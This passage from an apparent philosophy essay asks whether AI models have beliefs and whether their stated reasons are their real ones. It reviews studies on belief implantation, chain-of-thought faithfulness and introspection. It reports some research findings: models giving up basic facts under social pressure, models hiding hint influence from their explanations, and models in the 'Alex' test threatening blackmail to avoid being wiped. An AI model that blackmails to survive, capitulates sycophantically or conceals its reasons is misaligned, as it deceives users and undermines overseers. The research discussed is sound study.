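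The model's later use of the name would be more informative. A user could ask where Marion Starlight was born, see whether the model answers Arras, and ask about the name again much later in the conversation. The hypothesis that the model uses the name for Robespierre would predict its answers well if they kept fitting him, but not if they began to fit another revolutionary instead.

### Belief as a feeling of conviction

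The arguments so far concern what a system's outputs mean. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies makes experience essential to belief itself, arguing that to believe something is to feel convinced that it is true, or to be disposed to feel convinced. The disposition covers beliefs a person holds while thinking about something else. As an example of the feeling, he recalls doubting before the American election of November 2020 that Biden would win, growing more confident as the votes came in, and feeling convinced when the decisive results arrived.

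Smithies argues that feeling convinced is enough for belief, whatever the feeling causes. He imagines a man, Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Karl has plenty of evidence against this, and the feeling neither makes him anxious nor leads him to call the police. A functionalist would say that a state with so little effect is not a belief, and so would Schwitzgebel, who counts experience as only part of belief. Smithies replies that Karl is plainly irrational, both in feeling convinced without evidence and in failing to act on his conviction. Karl violates the norms for beliefs, and Smithies holds that any state subject to those norms is a belief.

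Smithies does not discuss AI in this paper, and its main argument would not rule out beliefs in machines. To conclude that an unfeeling assistant believes nothing, one also needs a claim he defends in earlier work, that belief requires a disposition to feel convinced. His argument about Karl might even support the view that the assistant has beliefs. People criticise AI assistants for ignoring evidence or contradicting themselves. If these are the criticisms that apply to beliefs, then by Smithies's principle the states they apply to are beliefs, whether or not the assistant feels anything.

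Smithies could answer that people criticise the assistant only as they would a faulty bathroom scale, and that nothing can be irrational unless it feels conviction. But he would then need a reason for tying rational criticism to feeling. He says it would be chauvinistic to deny Martians beliefs because of their physical make-up if the same norms govern their states. A deflationist can say it is also chauvinistic to deny a system beliefs because it lacks a feeling.

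### Claims tested against a shared world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, proposes a requirement that is easier to check: nothing has beliefs about the world we share unless it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can consult a book, ask someone who knows, or argue the matter out, but the chatbot can do none of these. The requirement is a condition on having any such beliefs at all, so Bob need not have checked this particular fact.

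Shanahan distinguishes the bare language model from the system built around it. He thinks it is a category mistake to attribute beliefs to the model, which only predicts sequences, but that a whole system might have them. Some systems of the time came closer to having beliefs than the chatbot did. In SayCan, which controlled a robot, a language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which were feasible. Shanahan still advises caution, partly because the robot used language in very limited ways and its language model had learned from text alone, without living among other speakers.

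Current agents with tools meet much more of his requirement. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again. If the pharmacy assistant has refused a customer, it can search her record, find the doctor's approval and withdraw the refusal.

Acting on the world also helps with a problem Shanahan raised about models that describe images. A model may describe a picture as showing a dog only because there is a kennel in it. An agent that controls a camera can check by looking again from another angle.

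Having tools is not enough, however, because an agent might read a failed test and report that it passed. An update may also last only as long as the conversation. And no tool can give a system the evolutionary history that humans share, which Shanahan thinks underlies our ordinary talk of belief. But he offers this history as a reason to use the word carefully, and says he is not defending any particular account of belief. A deflationist could agree with his view that asking whether a system "really" believes something amounts to asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the system.

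### Which requirements a deflationary account can accept

A deflationist can accept that people feel convinced of things, learn to talk by living among other speakers, and often speak with nested intentions. It takes a further argument to show that all belief requires any of this. Suppose we discovered that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, never feels convinced of anything, but still bets on football games, advises his clients and admits his mistakes. A deflationist would say that he has beliefs without the feeling that usually accompanies them in people. Smithies can't refute this just by pointing out that human believers have the feeling.

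Not all human belief requires nested intentions, since toddlers believe things before they have any such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions are easier for a deflationist to extend to machines. A deflationist can accept that a speaker means the animal by "bat" if a thought about the animal explains what the speaker says. She would add that a system has such a thought if attributing it to the system lets us predict enough of the system's later behavior.

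Shanahan's requirement is different, because a deflationist has her own reasons to apply it to every belief about the world. Responding to evidence is a large part of the role belief plays, whatever the believer is made of or feels. If the pharmacy assistant found the doctor's approval in the record and kept telling everyone there was none, a deflationist would have little reason to say it believed what it wrote.

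## Do AI systems behave coherently enough to count as believers?

If the pharmacy assistant once denied that an approval existed after finding it, we could call that a lapse, since human believers have lapses too. On a deflationary account, a system is not a believer if it lapses so often, or so badly, that attributing the belief to it no longer helps predict what it does. Experiments can measure how often language models lapse, but people disagree about what the lapses prove.

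Grzankowski and colleagues examined two strategies for debunking claims that language models have minds. The robustness strategy is to point out that a model does well on one version of a task and badly on another. The etiological strategy is to give a different causal explanation of the model's successes, based on how developers trained it or how it computes its output.

### Successes that do not generalise

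Suppose a student gets high marks on her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor will suspect that she memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that has an ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes elsewhere.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but think critics apply it too quickly, because a failure can have other causes. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model processes it. The model would then miscount because it has no direct access to the letters, not because it is unable to count.

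People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead of the father.

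Critics often suspect that a model has seen the test questions during training. They can write new questions, but changing the names in an old one hardly makes it new, and nobody has settled how new the questions must be for a test to be fair. It is also unclear which differences from people matter. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum face the same difficulty when they define belief by the laws of human psychology.

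The reply that something else caused the failure is easier for Fodor to give than for Dennett. A representationalist can say that the ability is an inner structure in the model and that something blocked it. A deflationist cannot appeal to an ability beyond the pattern of behavior, so she has to say what the model would do without the obstacle. In the "strawberry" case, she could put spaces between the letters and see whether the model then counts them correctly.

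### Explanations that appeal to training

According to some etiological arguments, we don't need beliefs to explain what a language model writes, because next-token prediction already explains all of it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an argument must show both that the two explanations compete and that next-token prediction is the better one.

Explaining a model's behavior by its beliefs often doesn't compete with explaining it by its computations, as Cappelen and Dever's reply about next-word prediction suggested. If neurons don't make human beliefs superfluous, a critic has to explain why matrix multiplication would make a model's beliefs superfluous. Training a model to predict the next word may even teach it to reason, since predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means completing a syllogism.

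The debunking explanation, that the model predicts the next token, is simpler, but it predicts very little because it fits whatever the model writes. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can track what other people believe predicts success on new tasks of that kind. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a critic who predicts failure when the details of a task change is relying on a further hypothesis, that the model uses superficial pattern matching. The facts about the model's training are compatible with both this hypothesis and the belief-tracking one, so the critic needs evidence about how robust the model's performance is.

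Grzankowski and colleagues allow that the strategy works better against claims that AI systems are conscious. Developers train models on many human descriptions of experience, which plausibly explains why models produce such descriptions without supposing that they feel anything.

Other etiological arguments are meant to show that a model has the wrong history to have a mind. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model cannot base its text on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues think post-training on human preferences may well teach a model to represent what readers think and want. They also doubt that anyone knows enough about minds to say what kind of history a mind requires.

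A deflationist can attribute beliefs to an AI system on the basis of its pattern of behaviour, however that pattern arose. But if the pattern breaks down, she has no other grounds for doing so.

### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to attribute mental states to language models as evidence that the models have those states, though this evidence can be overturned, as it was for users who thought ELIZA had a mind. They give it weight for states that can plausibly be analysed in undemanding terms, such as belief, desire and knowledge, and advise more caution about states such as consciousness.

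An obvious objection is that the undemanding analysis might be false, because human belief might require more than meeting Fodor's conditions. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model that met the conditions would still have what they call F-belief, a leaner state that is genuinely mental. They claim that the conditions pick out a real mental kind, because they recognise that their view would be trivial if "F-belief" were just a label for meeting those conditions.

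That claim needs more support, because someone who ties belief to feeling could agree that a model has F-beliefs and deny that they are mental. Modest inflationists also appeal to ordinary practice selectively. Some users think their chatbots are conscious, but modest inflationists give this much less weight than attributions of belief. Their conclusions therefore depend mostly on what they think each state requires. But whichever analysis of belief they choose, a model has to meet its conditions to count as a believer.

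### One number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether models meet the interpretationist's condition. They gave nine models decisions that depend on one unknown fact, and checked whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief in that fact, could predict the model's answers to many differently worded questions. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, and three sizes of Gemma 3.

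They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a profile of a real patient, including age, weight and medical history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

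Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard to the model, and 12 specified it in one of three ways:

- **Threshold:** screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
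- **Costs:** missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- **Bet:** win 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point if not.

Anyone who maximises expected value would make the same decision in all three examples. Smolin and Wilder also used versions equivalent to thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

They inferred the degree of belief from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases in which the model's answers differed and counting how often the prediction put them in the right order. Guessing would get half right. For the most capable models, the predictions got between 80 and 95 per cent right and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

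Allowing each model two hidden numbers per case instead of one hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked directly was over 90 per cent as useful as all its other answers combined.

One formula connects the degree of belief z with decisions that have a stated or implied threshold τ:

logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)], where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

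The bias α is a general tendency to say yes or no. The scale β measures how sharply the decision depends on the gap between belief and threshold. Suppose that a model has a scale of 4, no bias, and a degree of belief of 0.7 that a patient has the disease. With a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is

4 × (0.85 − 0) ≈ 3.39,

which corresponds to a 0.97 probability of saying yes. With a threshold of 0.8, it is

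4 × (0.85 − 1.39) ≈ −2.16,

and the probability falls to 0.10. The model will usually screen the patient under one instruction and not under the other, but its belief has not changed. With a scale of 1, the probabilities would be 0.70 and 0.37, so an observer who knew the belief would predict the decisions less well.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether the formula would transfer. They estimated α and β from two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked nearly all cases correctly and accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but for weaker models they lost much of their accuracy.

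The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. Many required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of thresholds or costs. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Because even the weaker models' answers vary together, Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but convert them inconsistently into probabilities and decisions.

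In a further test, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 began reasoning about a case without naming a probability. The models produced five such pieces of reasoning per case and were asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well than answers that shared the same reasoning. A model's degree of belief about a case therefore seems to develop partly as it reasons, which makes it harder to say what has the belief.

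Smolin and Wilder excluded any case where software could not read all 16 answers. This made little difference for most models, but it removed 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. That model's Werewolf score covers only the cases in which it followed the required format throughout.

### Would a risk calculator pass?

Suppose a hospital has a program that uses a formula to compute a patient's risk of kidney disease and recommends screening when the risk exceeds a threshold. If it were also programmed to convert costs and bets into thresholds, the computed risk would perfectly predict all its answers about that patient. Three such programs with a shared decision rule would even pass the test of transfer between domains. So passing the test cannot be enough to show that a system has beliefs, unless we are willing to say that these programs have them.

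A stricter interpretationist can exclude the calculator as she excluded the thermostat, because its formula predicts its answers as well as attributing beliefs to it would. Nobody has a comparable formula for GPT-5.6 Terra. The calculator also answers only the questions its programmer anticipated, while a language model can respond to an unfamiliar prompt. The experiment made little use of this difference. Asking both systems to explain the result to the patient's daughter, or to decide which blood test to order first, would show it better.

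Yes/no decisions about a single unknown are not typical of belief either. If the pharmacy assistant believes that the doctor has not approved a dose, and also that the surgery closes at six, it should ring the surgery before six. Neither belief alone would lead it to do so. Smolin and Wilder did not test how beliefs combine in this way or how they last through a long task. Their prompts also usually told the model what to aim for, so the experiment shows less about whether models have stable desires of their own. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that the study covers only one-off decisions, and that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models have beliefs.

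Each prompt repeated the full case description and asked the model to reason before answering. As with the manganese question, agreement between the answers may therefore show only that the model can work them out reliably. This objection is weak in the kidney cases, because a doctor also forms a view of a new patient by reading the notes.

### Stated probabilities, actions and axioms

Other studies have looked for conflicts between what models state and what they do. A 2025 study by Arka Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction of the beliefs they reported. Smolin and Wilder cite it as evidence that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent.

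Wilder also worked on an earlier test of this kind, reported in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models from several families for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill, also knowing its decision should not help us predict illness. Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 30 per cent risk but recommends treating only 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be ill, compared with 20 of the other 100, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities left out.

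Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in clinical tasks, but they were relatively small for the strongest models. A discrepancy is evidence against treating a model's report as an exact measure of its belief. The model may still have a belief, since some more precise degree of belief might explain both the report and the decision.

A different test is whether stated probabilities obey the axioms of probability. For example, the probabilities that it will rain tomorrow and that it won't should add up to 1. Rain should be at least as probable as rain with thunder, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models often broke such rules when researchers collected their answers in separate conversations. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Models also failed to update their probabilities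 accurately after new evidence when they had no chance to reason first.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier evidence, from 2024, that models break a rule about their own future forecasts. Suppose that a model puts the probability of heads on a biased coin at 0.6. It would raise this to 0.7 after seeing heads and lower it to 0.4 after seeing tails. Its expected next forecast is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58,

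when it should be 0.6. A coherent learner cannot expect evidence to move its forecast in a particular direction, because it would then have reason to change the forecast already.

These failures would rule out belief only if belief required obeying the axioms of logic and probability, which people also violate. Many people, for example, judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. The failures matter more if they make a model hard to predict, as they did with Smolin and Wilder's weaker models. There is some evidence that they become rarer as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models violated the axioms less often than smaller ones.

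### Giving up basic facts under pressure

Some beliefs support so many others that we expect people to keep them even when they lose an argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models protect such beliefs. They chose five facts: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is not flat, evolution occurred, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user challenged each fact in a 20-turn conversation without offering specific evidence against it.

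In some challenges, the user appealed to friendship, getting the model to agree that they were partners and then insisting that partners share their beliefs. In others, the user argued philosophically, getting the model to concede that its convictions were only statistics derived from text and then arguing that it could not be sure the Moon landings happened.

All eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment. Their eight successors from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did better, and some resisted appeals to friendship that had worked before. But they also gave way in the end, mostly to arguments about whether they could know anything.

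Sokol and colleagues repeated each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way in any of the five. A model that gave way at that turn in one conversation out of five, on average, would have a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

chance of getting a failure there. The results therefore show that a model can be talked out of a basic fact, but not how often this happens.

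A transcript of a model agreeing that the Earth is flat shows only what the model wrote in that conversation. To test whether it relies on that claim, a tester could then ask it to plan the shortest flight from London to Tokyo. A route over the Arctic would suggest that the model had gone along with the user while still relying on a round Earth.

Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these facts did not function as core beliefs in their test. They note that no model maintained that 2 + 2 = 4 while admitting that it could not answer the sceptic. They expect that people would do this more often, but they did not test any people.

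### Changing a belief or playing a part

An AI system can change its answer and still be coherent, because beliefs ought to change with the evidence. If an AI pharmacy assistant has said that a doctor has not approved a dose, and a new prompt tells it that the doctor has just approved the dose by telephone, it should change its answer. It would be worrying if an appeal to friendship had the same effect, because that is not evidence of the doctor's approval.

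Prompts can make it hard to tell what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that when a model contradicts what it wrote in another conversation, researchers may call it deceptive even though the prompt has changed its belief. They also find it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is only role-playing as instructed.

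Smith and colleagues recommend comparing the model's behaviour across closely related prompts. For example, if the pharmacy assistant is playing a doctor who has approved the dose, an auditor could send a real order for the drug during the game and see whether the assistant releases it.

Beliefs can also shift without any visible contradiction. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes/no questions about it. A model that chose a penguin and confirmed that the object is a bird and cannot fly could then switch to an ostrich without contradicting either answer. An interpretationist who looked only at the answers would not detect the switch. The study therefore tracks how the model's probabilities for the possible objects change from turn to turn.

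### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and test how widely it affects the model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents that presupposed a falsehood, for example that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks that depended on the falsehood only indirectly: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

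The implanted facts usually affected the model's work on such tasks and mostly survived direct challenges. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns. Putting the same claims in a persuasive prompt also affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. In a separate experiment, giving a trained Qwen3-32B more time to reason made little difference.

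The method worked less well for falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Neither "it believes the false law" nor "it believes the true one" predicts its behaviour in both tasks. On Schwitzgebel's account, this would be an in-between case. It resembles David Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street, although Lewis did not have both beliefs in view at once.

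Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, where ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Probes they trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods could still identify most of them, except the most plausible ones. But these probes might have picked up traces of the invented documents' style, since those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the result does not show that the model disbelieved the claims.

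The cake experiment is also a good reply to the claim that training makes beliefs superfluous. The model sets the oven to 450°F because researchers trained it to accept that temperature. This training explains how the model acquired the belief, but attributing the belief to it still helps us predict what it will do in tasks quite unlike its training documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any facts placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training, such responses rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Activations associated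 with words such as "false" and "wrong" were also much weaker than in the original model. But the trained model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger's measure is strict, because a speaker can mention a source and still believe what it says. A pharmacist who says "according to the record, there is no approval" usually believes that there is none. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for relying on the facts without mentioning where they came from. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, since the model may have learned to hide the source without relying on the facts any more deeply.

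On a deflationary account, training a model to behave in every way as though cakes bake at 450°F would give it that belief, but training it only to avoid one telltale phrase would not. To tell the difference, a tester needs tasks that the training did not cover, such as writing code for an oven.

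## Are the reasons a model states the reasons for what it did?

A model that learns to leave out where it got a fact may also mislead people about why it gave an answer. The same may be true of the pharmacy assistant when it refuses to double a dose and cites the pharmacy's policy. The policy supports the refusal, but the model may have refused only out of a habit acquired in post-training.

### Supporting an answer and producing it

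On Brandom's account of commitment and entitlement, an assistant gives a reason for a refusal when it cites a policy that supports the refusal and that it can defend. A deflationist can accept this without asking what caused the refusal. She has more trouble saying what it is to act on a reason. Davidson could say that a woman with two reasons to hoover early acts on whichever one caused her to do it. A deflationist who doesn't want to rely on inner causes needs another way to tell which reason the woman acted on.

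An observer can test a stated reason by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. If a woman hoovers early to annoy her neighbour, she probably won't bother when he is on holiday. Similarly, suppose an assistant refuses to change a dose and cites a policy on who may change doses. An auditor could rewrite the policy so that a pharmacist may also do so, then tell the assistant that a pharmacist has approved the change. An assistant that acts on the policy should now agree. If it still refuses and still cites the policy, the policy was probably not its reason.

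Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations of a model's behaviour by whether they predict the effects of such edits. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function, randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

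The names explain the answer, but they are not a reason for it, because calling a parameter "max" is no evidence of what the function returns. A deflationist should therefore say that a model acts on a reason only if the reason supports what the model did, or at least seems to, and the model's behaviour changes with the reason as that support would lead us to expect.

### Slipping a hint into the question

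Researchers test chains of thought with a similar edit. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to that answer, they count how often its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. They found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

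Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He left one kind out of the main count because it only reordered the options. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
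|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by getting into the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The figures depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same answers differently gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement.

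Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with what the hint said. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, and any added text can change the answer when a model is almost as likely to give another. If this produced the hinted answer by chance in 2 per cent of the 5,976 runs for each kind of hint, about 120 of the 650 changes in the table's first row would be accidents. Even if the model had acknowledged the hint in none of those 120, leaving them out would raise the acknowledgement rate only from 35.5 to about 44 per cent. Such accidents could therefore explain only a small part of the difference between hints.

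A model normally gives its reasons to other people in its final answer, not in its chain of thought. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword search is crude, but the gap is too large to be explained by the method. A user who read only the final answer would usually see an argument for the chosen option and no sign that a professor's opinion had affected the choice.

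A model's stated reasons can also leave out influences that no experimenter introduced. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models given naturally worded questions sometimes showed systematic biases that their reasoning did not mention. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still had the problem.

A model can leave out one influence on its answer and still report others correctly, so an omission does not show that the stated reasons had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. To find out whether the stated reasons affected the answer, researchers have to change the written reasoning.

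### Changing the written steps

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain can help produce the answer, but it may not. For example, Barman and colleagues found that a model gave the right sum after writing steps that led to a wrong one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires anything in the prompt that affects the answer to do so through the written reasoning.

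Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the effect of single sentences in a chain of thought by resampling. They kept the chain up to a chosen sentence, had the model rewrite the rest 100 times, and compared the outcomes when the new text began with a different thought. A model often comes back to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they also repeated the process until the idea stayed out of the whole chain.

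They applied the method to a well-known test in which a model plays an office assistant called Alex. The model reads in emails that the company will wipe Alex at five o'clock and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their chains of thought contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and readers naturally take these as the reason for the threat.

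In four models, sentences about survival were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the model did. Macar and colleagues measured the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities, and found values of about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would mean the blackmail rate changed from 50 to about 54 per cent. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect.

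This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not drive the threats. It is weaker evidence that survival was not a reason for them, because the emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt, and a model could respond to them without writing anything about survival. Macar and colleagues say the result is not definitive, since the written text may differ from what happens inside the model. To test whether the threatened shutdown was the reason, an auditor should also edit the emails so that Alex faces no shutdown, and see whether the threats stop.

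In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the same model the question without the hint, along with the opening sentences of that chain, and let it finish the reasoning. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30 per cent less often than without it.

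On the "nudged reasoning" view, the hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, and the resulting argument then helps to produce the answer. Similarly, a juror who trusts a confident colleague might go back over the evidence and notice mainly what supports his view. She would be sincere in saying that the evidence persuaded her, although she would have weighed it differently without him. The hint could also have influenced the answer more directly. The experiment tests what the written argument can do without the hint, so it doesn't measure how much the hint affected the answer in other ways when it was present.

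A respectable reason can mislead if something else nudged the model towards it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a computing job, changing only the name on each CV. The considerations the model raised depended partly on whether the name suggested a Black woman or a White man, and calling a candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. In a statistical analysis, differences in what the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on its decisions. So the model could have acted on the reason "overqualified", and a candidate could still complain that it would not have come up under another name.

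### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can also explain an answer after giving it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

Their tracing of the network's activity showed instead that one group of features estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. Another group worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combined these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The same features were active in the conversation in which the model described carrying the 1.

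Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned its own way of adding separately, without anyone describing the method to it. Their evidence comes from a simplified copy of the network, and they say the technique gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. But they also tested some of the addition features by changing them in the original network. When they replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for two numbers ending in 9, the last digit of a prediction changed from 5 to 8, as it should.

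The model's explanation is a sound justification, because carrying the 1 does show that the answer is 95, but it is false as an account of how the model got that answer. The mistake doesn't involve quus, since the method the model describes and the one it used are both ways of adding.

A deflationist may be able to say that the explanation is false even though both methods give 95, because different methods tend to produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 and would hardly ever get 105, whereas a bad estimate of the size could lead to either. If the model's mistakes on many sums went in both directions, an observer would have grounds to doubt the explanation without examining the network's internals. If no pattern of mistakes or delays ever separated the two methods, a strict deflationist would have to say that there was nothing for the explanation to be wrong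 about. That is hard to accept, because the question was about a process that engineers can examine. She would do better to limit her account to reasons and beliefs, and leave questions about methods of calculation to the engineers.

### Reports on inner states

The addition case leaves open whether models can ever report correctly on what happens inside them. To test this at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations that go with a word such as "dust", added that pattern to the network while it was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to name the word and report the injection before the word appeared in its own text, because it could have guessed from that text.

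Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one, so the successes were not lucky guesses. Lindsey stresses that the model usually failed, and that the vivid details in successful reports may be invented. The 20 per cent figure may not hold for the stronger models Anthropic has since released.

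In another experiment, closer to the question of reasons, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant to write therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on the text.

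Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show a model monitoring its own states. They added trials that used an odd prompt instead of an injection to push the model towards a concept. Four publicly available models often mistook these prompts for injections, which suggests that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what kind of thing it is. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large public models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept. When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to choose something common and concrete, such as an apple.

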